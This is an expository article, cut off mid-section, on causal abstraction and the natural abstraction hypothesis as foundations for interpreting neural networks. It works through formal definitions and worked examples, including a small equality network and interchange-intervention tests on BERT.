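# Causal and natural abstractions as foundations for interpreting neural networks

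## What does it mean to explain a neural network at a higher level?

Causal abstraction and the theory of natural abstractions both concern simple descriptions of complicated systems. Causal abstraction grew out of the formal study of cause and effect, and it defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The theory of natural abstractions comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it concerns why different learners might end up with the same concepts. Both are relevant to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers can read every number in a network, but they usually still cannot explain how it does what it does.

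### A network with every weight in view

A neural network turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. The second layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. It starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the error.

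Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to write out. It has four inputs (here each is 0 or 1), two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its simple function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
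- Second layer: k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- Output: y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first layer's activations are (1, 0, 0, 0), the second layer's are (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the output is 0. A reader could work through all sixteen inputs this way without noticing that the network computes whether two pairs stand in the same relation. The output is 0 when the values match in both pairs or differ in both, and 0.01 when they match in only one. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use versions of it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals.

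A full trace of a neural network's computation is an explanation of a sort. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this trace is always available and even amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. But it is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly argue that one could in principle write a large language model as a single enormous composite function, but that the formula would not explain what the model does in any particular context.

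### Marr's levels, and plausible stories

Researchers usually describe higher-level explanations using terms from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as putting a list in order. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, such as repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. The implementation level is the physical realisation of the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models, placing the weights and units at the implementation level.

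Interpretability researchers mostly want explanations at the algorithmic level. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark's recent paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* claims that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add two numbers by manipulating their helices, a procedure it calls the "Clock" algorithm. Schoolchildren instead add digit by digit and carry the one. Both procedures give 17 for 12 + 5, so correct answers alone cannot show which one a system uses.

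The small network above has the same problem. One algorithm for its task compares the first two inputs, compares the last two, and then checks whether the two results agree. A second compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then does the same check. A third counts the ones and checks whether the count is even. All three give the right answer on all sixteen input combinations. But the second does not describe what the hidden layers compute. The first and third inputs match in (0, 0, 0, 0) and differ in (1, 1, 0, 0), yet these two cases produce identical activations in both hidden layers, so the first hidden layer has already lost the information the second algorithm needs.

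In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the term "just-so" stories for accounts that aren't grounded in a model's internal workings, and they want a definition that rules these out. A reader can do that by inspection in a network with thirty-six weights, but not in one with billions. In a network that large, a researcher may think of a sensible algorithm and find activations that correlate with its steps, even though the network doesn't work that way.

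It is also unclear how much the algorithmic level can offer for large networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that what people call understanding requires a compact description, and that a network with broad abilities may not have one. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. At the time, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had not been compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions meant nothing to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to the many facts about the world that no principle generates, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They also questioned the analogy with a gas, which physicists can summarise by temperature and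 pressure, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique.

The argument is strong against the hope of a short, complete account of everything a capable network does, but weaker against an account of one behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that approximate models of something like eye movement could be useful. We can also describe how a network looks up stored facts while leaving the facts themselves as a long table. The argument still gives us reason to expect that an algorithm of a few steps will normally be an approximation, valid on some range of inputs.

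### Causal models and interventions

Correct outputs alone do not show which algorithm a system uses, so both philosophers and computer scientists have settled on identifying it through experiments that change the system. The formal tool for this is the causal model, which consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that sets a variable's value from the values of other variables.

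Consider a causal model with three variables: an input X, Y = 2X, and Z = Y + 1. When X is 3, Y is 6 and Z is 7. An intervention overrides how a variable gets its value, in the simplest case by fixing it to a constant. If we fix Y at 10, it no longer depends on X. X is still 3, because changing a variable does not affect its causes, and Z becomes 11.

If we change one mechanism so that Z = 2X + 1, this second model gives the same X, Y and Z as the first on every input. Observation alone therefore can't distinguish the two models, but an intervention can. If we set Y to 10 while X is 3, Z stays at 7 in the second model because nothing there depends on Y.

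Probing, one of the oldest methods in interpretability, has this problem. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe that reads Y would recover X perfectly in both models. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see what changes.

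A neural network is already a causal model. The small one has thirteen variables (its inputs, activations and output), and its weights determine the mechanisms. The literature calls the network the low-level model and the proposed algorithm, written as a separate causal model, the high-level model. Interventions can then test whether the algorithm is right about the network. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. The compare-each-pair algorithm implies that forcing its first verdict to "match" would flip the answer. In the network, h₁ and h₂ are both zero whenever the first pair matches, so the corresponding experiment is to fix both at zero. The output does flip, from 0.01 to 0.

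Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the general view that explaining a behaviour means finding what makes a difference to it and being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. They acknowledge that not every philosopher accepts computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, but nearly all the work on causal abstraction starts from that premise. Artificial neural networks suit this approach unusually well because anyone with the weights can set one neuron to an exact value without changing the others, as often as they like, which a neuroscientist can rarely do in a brain.

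### Features and directions

The experiment just described fixed h₁ and h₂ together because neither alone shows whether the two values in the first pair differ. When the pair is (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and when it is (0, 1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 when the values differ and 0 when they match. Interpretability researchers use the term "feature" for a quantity like this, which a network represents in its activations, often across many neurons.

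If we treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, then h₁ + h₂ measures how far the point lies along a particular direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks in general encode features this way, in directions or in linear subspaces (planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). The idea goes back to connectionist research in the 1980s, and much current practice relies on it. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and co-workers found that no grouping of individual neurons matched the pair-by-pair algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

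It is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in nested "onion" patterns, where the size of a vector gives a symbol's position. No linear reading recovers these patterns. They also cite features in pretrained language models that irreducibly take up more than one dimension, but these are a problem only for the version of the hypothesis that requires single directions. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role has a non-linear representation. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it is limited because most of the studies they list looked only for linear representations.

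### Measuring what one variable reveals about another

Natural abstractions require a different vocabulary, that of probability and information. Suppose one coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Someone picks one of them at random, and an observer sees only the flips. Two flips of the chosen coin will agree 82 percent of the time, and the observer can explain this by supposing that both flips depend on which coin was picked. Which coin was picked is a latent variable, meaning a variable that is not observed directly but is included in a model to explain the observations.

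The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. It is 1 bit for the choice between two equally likely coins and 0 for a variable whose value is certain. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after learning Y. After one flip the observer is 90 percent sure of the coin, which leaves 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), so a single flip gives 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A conditional entropy of zero means Y determines X, and a mutual information of zero means the two are independent.

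### Two questions

The subject's two main questions are whether a given algorithm accurately describes a given network, and whether there are concepts that any good learner would share, whatever its design.

From 2017 on, researchers in causal modelling, including Krzysztof Chalupka, Paul Rubenstein, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, worked out when a causal model with a few coarse variables legitimately simplifies one with many fine ones. Rubenstein's group introduced the notion of an exact transformation, which later definitions build on. They did not have language models particularly in mind, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list weather patterns and human brains among the early applications. Researchers began steadily applying the theory to neural networks, treating them as algorithms to be tested, in about 2020.

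The second question came from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who reached it by thinking about bacteria and stock markets. In the alignment podcast episode AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing goals, while their actual models of it are large systems of equations in which no goal is visible. He saw the same problem in neural networks. His post *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the example of a simulation of every molecule in a forest, which contains all there is to know about the trees but doesn't identify which molecules make up a tree. In some trained networks, by contrast, a single neuron or direction responds to trees, and this happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets. Wentworth proposed that this is because "tree" is a concept many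 kinds of learner would form, an idea that became the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Researchers want a foundation for interpretability partly for safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presents insight into a model's mechanisms as a way to check whether the model shares human values and deserves trust, but this check is of little use if the account of the mechanism is plausible and unsupported. Interpretability has also accumulated many methods, and without common definitions it is hard to say whether two of them measure the same thing. Wentworth gave the more basic reason that a network might contain a simple representation of human values and researchers could still fail to recognise it, because they do not know what kind of mathematical object they are looking for.

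The two questions also depend on each other. To test an algorithm against a network, researchers must first choose the algorithm's variables, and causal modelling by itself provides little guidance on how to choose them. If all good learners share some concepts, those would be the obvious variables to try first.

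## When does a simple causal model correctly describe a detailed one?

Medical researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but raising it led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the conflict to a bad choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus they cite, LDL promotes heart disease while HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. No mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease could agree with the detailed model, which treats LDL and HDL separately, under both diets. A simple model that uses only total cholesterol is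 therefore not a correct summary of the detailed one.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a definition. It involves a low-level model L, a high-level model H and two maps between them. Each model comes with a set of interventions that the modeller cares about, which may be much smaller than the set of all possible ones. The first map, τ (tau), translates each state of the low-level model, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of the high-level model. The second, ω (omega), translates interventions on the low-level model into interventions on the high-level one. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every low-level intervention i in the chosen set,

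τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. To get the left side, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the resulting state. To get the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and run that. Both sides must give the same high-level state. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition this way for neural networks, where nothing is random. The original version is for models with random background conditions, and it requires both sides to give the same probability distribution.

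The definition also puts two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus further changes, the same must hold for their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues show why the second condition is needed with an example in which X₁ is always 1 unless someone intervenes, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable Y is their sum. Fixing X₂ at 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing X₁ at 0 as well makes it 0. If ω translates these interventions as "fix Y at 1" and "fix Y at 0", the equation holds for both. But the translations conflict, even though the second low-level intervention only adds to the first.

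Some averages pass the test. If Z = 3W₁ + 3W₂, then Z is six times the average of W₁ and W₂, so any two values with the same average give the same Z. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for many causes and many effects, provided that each cause has the same total influence. LDL and HDL fail this condition because their influences have opposite signs. Under suitable conditions, a simple model can also leave out variables or replace a process that settles over time with a model of its equilibrium.

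All these results depend on which interventions the modeller includes. In the averaging example, the experimenter has to fix W₁ and W₂ together. Fixing W₁ alone would leave the average varying with W₂, and no intervention on the average would have the same effect.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

This freedom to choose the interventions also makes the definition too permissive. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows this with two unrelated models, say, of a thermostat and an election. Neither model allows any interventions, and each runs under only one set of background conditions, so each reaches a single state. If τ sends every state of the first model to the state the second one reaches, the equation holds trivially. A map built the same way in the other direction also works, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

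Their first remedy is to require agreement under all background conditions, and they call the result a uniform transformation. In a neural network, the inputs serve as the background conditions, so an algorithm that describes the network must match it on rare inputs as well as common ones.

Even a uniform transformation can connect models with different causal structures. In another of their examples, both models have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second neither variable affects the other. The only interventions allowed are fixing X₁ in the first model and fixing both variables to the same value in the second. τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω translates "fix X₁ at 1" as "fix both at 1". The resulting states always match, so each model counts as a description of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. This happens because ω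 turns an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two, while τ treats the variables as the same in both models.

Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ instead of choosing it freely. A low-level intervention fixes some variables and leaves a set of states possible. Applying τ to each of these states gives a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention leaves exactly this set possible, ω translates the low-level intervention into that intervention. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation.

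They also require τ to reach every high-level state. Otherwise, someone could take any model, add a switch that is always on, make up any behaviour for when it is off, and present the larger model as an abstraction of the smaller one. A high-level model that meets these two requirements, and agrees with the low-level model under all background conditions, is a τ-abstraction of it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on τ-abstraction because exact transformation is "arguably too flexible".

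A modeller can still leave awkward interventions out of a τ-abstraction, but a strong τ-abstraction must cover every possible intervention on the high-level model and every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics that fails this test. The low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, any combination of energies is still possible, given the right velocity and height, so the derived ω translates this intervention as "do nothing". But if the object has a velocity and height of 1, changing its mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies. The two models agree again if we allow only interventions that set all three low-level variables at once, so the energies still form a useful τ-abstraction.

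Another of their examples is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. Nobody can set the two counts independently, so a strong abstraction is again impossible.

In both examples, two high-level variables depend on the same part of the low-level model: the mass in the first, and the upper-left quarter of the grid in the second. Constructive abstraction, the strictest notion in the sequence, excludes this overlap. It requires a strong τ-abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and each high-level variable depends only on its own group. A leftover group may correspond to nothing at the high level. For instance, a high-level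 model of 99 voters might have three variables, each the total for a separate group of 33.

Beckers and Halpern thought constructive abstraction would probably be the most useful notion in practice, and research on neural networks has largely adopted it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a researcher only has to specify how each high-level variable depends on its group, because this determines τ.

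Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) disputes this with examples of strong abstractions in which the high-level variables do not correspond to separate groups of low-level ones.

### The equality network, worked through

The small network for hierarchical equality is simple enough that we can check the pair-by-pair algorithm against it by hand.

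Let p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|. At least one of the units h₁ and h₂ is always zero, and their sum is p. Likewise, h₃ + h₄ = q. In the second hidden layer, k₁ + k₂ = |p − q| and k₃ + k₄ = p + q. The output is therefore

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and we read an output of 0 as "true" and a positive output as "false". On binary inputs, p and q can each be only 0 or 1, so there are four cases.

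| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Value before the final ReLU | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | true |

This shows only that the network gives the right answers. To show that the pair-by-pair algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, we need a grouping, and the results have to agree under interventions. The algorithm, written as a causal model, has four inputs A₁ to A₄, a verdict B₁ on the first pair, a verdict B₂ on the second, and an answer C. Geiger, Harding and Icard group the network's variables as follows:

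- Each input Aᵢ corresponds to xᵢ.
- B₁ corresponds to the group {h₁, h₂}, and is "match" if the two units are equal.
- B₂ corresponds to {h₃, h₄} in the same way.
- C corresponds to y, and is "true" if y is 0 or less.
- The second hidden layer, k₁ to k₄, goes into the leftover group.

Now take the input (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second differs. The output is 0.01, or "false". If we fix (h₁, h₂) at (1, 0), p becomes 1 while q stays at 1, and the output changes to 0. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm fixes B₁ at "differ". Both verdicts are then "differ", so the algorithm's answer becomes "true" as well.

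The other interventions on the hidden groups work the same way. The first hidden layer affects the output only through the sums p and q, so whatever we do to {h₁, h₂}, {h₃, h₄} or both, we end up in one of the four rows of the table. In each row, the algorithm gives the same answer as the network. Fixing y corresponds to fixing C.

Fixing h₁ alone does not correspond to any intervention on the simple model. Setting h₁ to 0 turns "differ" into "match" when the first pair is (1, 0) but changes nothing when the pair is (0, 1), and no single intervention on B₁ has both effects.

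The proof also depends on restricting (h₁, h₂) to the three settings that binary inputs can produce: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose we forced both units to 0.5 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0). The units are equal, so B₁ should be "match" and the answer "true". But p is now 1, and the network's output is 0.01, or "false". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this problem by allowing partial maps, which cover only the settings that arise. Beckers and Halpern had required maps to cover every setting. The relaxed version suits neural networks, whose activations could in principle take any value, but we may learn nothing from a constructive abstraction about how a network behaves when someone pushes its activations outside their normal range.

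Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build the grouping and maps of any constructive abstraction. The equality network needs all three.

1. Marginalization removes variables. We drop k₁ to k₄, and y becomes a direct function of the first hidden layer.
2. Variable merge combines variables. The units h₁ and h₂ become one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and so do h₃ and h₄.
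3. Value merge combines values. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "differ", and (0, 0) becomes "match".

The last operation has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. Stephen Yablo described a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Merging all the shades into "red" gives a cause at the right level of detail. Likewise, the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no effect on the network's answer.

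These operations can also introduce causal cycles into a model that had none. Geiger and colleagues apply them to bubble sort, which orders a list by swapping neighbours. They start with a model that has a separate variable for each comparison and for each list position on each pass. Marginalization removes the comparisons, and variable merge then combines the whole history of each position into one variable. These histories depend on each other, so the model now contains cycles. Finally, value merge replaces each history with the value it settles on, which leaves a model that turns unsorted lists into sorted ones.

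### Features that share neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, but trained networks usually spread several features over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that the earlier theory cannot handle this overlap.

They illustrate the problem with a small model that computes whether two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, are both 1. Between the inputs and the output are two neurons that hold the input values after a rotation by 20 degrees:

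- Y₁ = 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂
- Y₂ = −0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

Both neurons carry information about both inputs. Suppose we want to change the encoded value of X₁ from 1 to 0 and leave the encoded value of X₂ alone. If X₂ is 1, the neurons have to go from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94). If X₂ is 0, they have to go from (0.94, −0.34) to (0, 0). The target values depend on X₂, so we cannot do this by fixing the neurons to constants. We need an operation that computes the values the neurons would have had and changes only the component that encodes X₁.

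Geiger and colleagues call such an operation an interventional. It takes a model's existing mechanisms and returns new ones. Fixing a variable to a constant is the special case where the new mechanism does not depend on the old one. An interventional can also fix just one digit of a number. If a mechanism produces 347, fixing the tens digit at 9 gives 397, and the other two digits still come from the original mechanism.

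Interventionals are so general that they include every possible way of turning one model into another with the same variables. Most of these do not isolate anything we would want to call a part of the system, so the theory needs a way to pick out the ones that do. Ordinary interventions obey two laws:

- If two interventions fix different variables, their order does not matter.
- If two interventions fix the same variable, the second cancels the first.

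A set of operations that combine in the same way as ordinary interventions forms an intervention algebra. Operations that fix digits qualify, because we can set the tens and units digits in either order, and if we set the tens digit twice, only the second setting counts. We can therefore treat the digits as separate variables, even though the model has only one variable for the whole number. An operation that flips whatever binary value a mechanism produces does not qualify, because applying it twice restores the original value, whereas applying an intervention twice must have the same effect as applying it once.

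A bijective translation is a one-to-one map from the states of a model to states described by a different set of variables, so it loses no information. To find the new mechanisms, we translate a state back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms and translate the result forward again. For the rotated neurons, the translation rotates them back by 20 degrees. One new variable then holds X₁ and the other holds X₂, and fixing either to a constant is an ordinary intervention.

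Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation, and that ordinary interventions on the new variables correspond to interventionals on the old ones that form an intervention algebra. This lets them define modular features as any set of variables that forms an intervention algebra and that a bijective translation makes accessible. Rotations should be the only translations interpretability needs if the linear representation hypothesis is true, but the definition also works with non-linear translations if it is false.

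Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two ideas to define when a system implements an algorithm. After the system is translated into new variables, the algorithm must be a constructive abstraction of the translated system. The pair-by-pair algorithm can describe the trained equality network in this way, with a rotation supplying the new variables.

The definition leaves open which translations we should allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard show why that choice is difficult. They describe a circuit for the equality task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable separately records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A translation that replaces D₂ with whether the second pair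 matches turns the circuit into the pair-by-pair algorithm.

To force the first verdict to "match" in the original circuit, the intervention must fix D₁ at 1 and also rebuild D₂ so that it compares only the last two inputs. It is doubtful that this much rewiring counts as setting a variable that was already there. The definition allows this translation, but the translation itself performs part of the algorithm's computation. If any invertible map is acceptable, the requirement may exclude very little.

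### Approximate abstraction

An exact transformation either holds or does not, and a single disagreement is enough to break it. Rubenstein and colleagues already suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables might be preferable to an accurate but complicated one. Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of approximate transformation, which replaces the equation with a score. To compute it, a researcher has to choose three things:

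- a function Sim that measures how similar two high-level states are
- a probability distribution P over the interventions to test
- a statistic S, such as the average, to summarise the results

To compute the score, we draw interventions i from P and apply S to the resulting values of Sim(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))). If the score exceeds a chosen cutoff η, the high-level model is an η-approximate abstraction. The most common score in interpretability is the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An interchange intervention sets variables to the values they take on other inputs.

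The choice of statistic and distribution can make a large difference. Suppose the equality network's inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, like the shades of grey in a digital image. If the two numbers within each pair differ, the answer should be "true". But when p is larger than q, the value before the final ReLU is 0.01p − 1.99q, which is positive whenever p is more than 199 times q. So if the numbers in one pair differ by 1 and those in the other differ by 200, the output is 0.01 and the network is wrong.

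If we draw all four numbers uniformly at random, this happens on about one input in 1,300, so the network and the algorithm agree 99.92 percent of the time. Most people would call that an excellent approximation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* instead uses the largest distance over all interventions. By that standard, if we compare only the answers "true" and "false", the approximation is as bad as possible, because the answers differ on at least one input. The average agreement would also fall to zero if every input combined a barely visible difference with a very large one.

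Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 would move the failures further out but would not remove them for all real-valued inputs. At exactly 1, the output would always be 0 because |p − q| is never larger than p + q, so the network would answer "true" to everything.

Geiger and colleagues accept that no single score is right for every purpose. They suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful description on some kinds of input and a looser one elsewhere. A high average score is weak evidence for safety if the rare disagreements fall on the inputs that matter most, so researchers who claim that an algorithm approximately describes a network should specify which interventions they tested and how often they sampled each kind.

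### A category-theoretic account

By the 2020s there were many related definitions of causal abstraction and no agreement on which to use when. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many of them are versions of one idea from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They treat a model as something that answers queries. One query might be how the outputs depend on the inputs, and another how the outputs change if we fix a particular variable. For each high-level query Q_H there must be a matching low-level query Q_L such that

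τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

where ∘ means "after". Answering the query at the low level and then translating must give the same result as translating first and answering at the high level. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation.

Lorenz and Tull's framework includes exact transformation and constructive abstraction as special cases. It also covers abstractions based on interchange interventions, and Q-τ consistency, a condition from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) that requires agreement on particular queries. Lorenz and Tull formally define distributed abstraction, where features share neurons, which they say earlier work had left implicit. The low-level model doesn't have to be a classical causal model, and they use the framework to define when a simple causal model describes a quantum circuit.

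Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction that earlier definitions conflated. An upward abstraction translates specific low-level interventions into high-level ones, as ω does. In the equality network, "fix h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0" becomes "fix B₁ at differ". A downward abstraction matches the high-level query "fix B₁", which specifies no value, with "fix h₁ and h₂". Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental. It describes how the parts of the two models correspond, and the translations of specific interventions follow from this correspondence.

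The framework also led Lorenz and Tull to define a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the results of running two models under interventions. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each mechanism of the high-level model to correspond to some arrangement of low-level mechanisms. The equality network appears to meet this requirement on the activations that its binary inputs produce. The mechanisms of h₁ and h₂ implement that of B₁, those of h₃ and h₄ implement that of B₂, and those of the second hidden layer and output together implement that of C. Lorenz and Tull prove that the stricter notion amounts to certain conditions on how the low-level variables are grouped, but leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

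## How is the match between a network and an algorithm tested?

We could prove with a little algebra that the pair-by-pair algorithm matches the equality network. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of weights, so researchers instead perform matching interventions on the network and the algorithm and count how often the two give the same output. They must set the activations to sensible values, because arbitrary ones, such as the 0.5 we tried for h₁ and h₂, can break a match that otherwise holds.

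### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations at some location. They then run the network on a base input, replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and let the computation continue. They do the same in the algorithm with the corresponding variable.

The equality network outputs 0.01, or "false", on both the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0). The source sets (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0), the same values we fixed by hand for this base earlier. Copying them into the base run therefore changes the output to 0, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. The source's own output is "false", so the new output was not simply copied from the source.

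Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The equality network has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 pairs of base and source, few enough to check every pair for three different hypotheses:

| Variable in the algorithm | Activations swapped | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first two inputs match | h₁ and h₂ | 256 | 100% |
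| Whether the first two inputs match | h₁ only | 176 | 69% |
| Whether the first and third inputs match | h₁ and h₂ | 128 | 50% |

Chance is 50 percent here. In half of the pairs, the first two inputs have the same relation in the source as in the base, so the algorithm predicts no change. Swapping activations that have no effect on the output would match the algorithm's prediction in those pairs. If the relation differed in only one pair out of ten, the same swap would score 90 percent, so a score means little without a baseline.

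A score between chance and 100 percent has several possible explanations. The 69 percent in the table comes from testing the right algorithm at half of the right location. A wrong algorithm could get a similar score if its variable is correlated with one the network uses. The right algorithm could also get such a score if the network makes mistakes, because an algorithm that always solves the task cannot predict them.

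A perfect score is more informative. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. But for most networks, researchers can test only a sample of pairs. Even if the match is perfect, other algorithms may match too, and a sufficiently flexible search can produce spurious matches.

### An early test on language

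*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from MQNLI, a dataset built from templates full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The labels came from a tree-shaped algorithm that works out how the corresponding words in the two sentences relate, then the corresponding phrases, and finally the whole sentences. After training on this dataset, the language model BERT got 88 percent of the test examples right, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, got 46 percent. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree-shaped algorithm.

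"Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" tested one node of the algorithm's tree at a time, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences. It sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs of base and source. For each pair, it swapped the source's activations into the base's run at each candidate location. It then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicted. To rule out trivial successes, at least one swap in the set had to change the answer. For almost every node, BERT had a set covering a significant share of the 1,000 examples. The BiLSTM's sets were much smaller.

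This suggests that BERT had partly learned the tree. But the researchers selected each set of examples after seeing the results, and had no independent description of which ones belonged in it. So we can't tell in advance whether the algorithm will hold for a new sentence.

Using probes, the researchers could decode the relation between the objects from nearly every location they checked, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few. The interventions worked best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

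### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 experiments swapped the whole activation vector at a location, and the researchers had to try the locations one by one. Swapping a smaller group of neurons does not help if features share neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a close relative of the rotated network described earlier. It checks whether two binary inputs are both 1, using two neurons:

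- H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂
- H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

The network's answer is "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. On the base (0, 1), the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". On the source (1, 1), the values are (0.60, 1.28). If an algorithm stores X₁ and X₂ separately, taking X₁ from the source changes its answer on the base to "true". But if we copy only H₁ from the source into the network, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network's answer stays "false".

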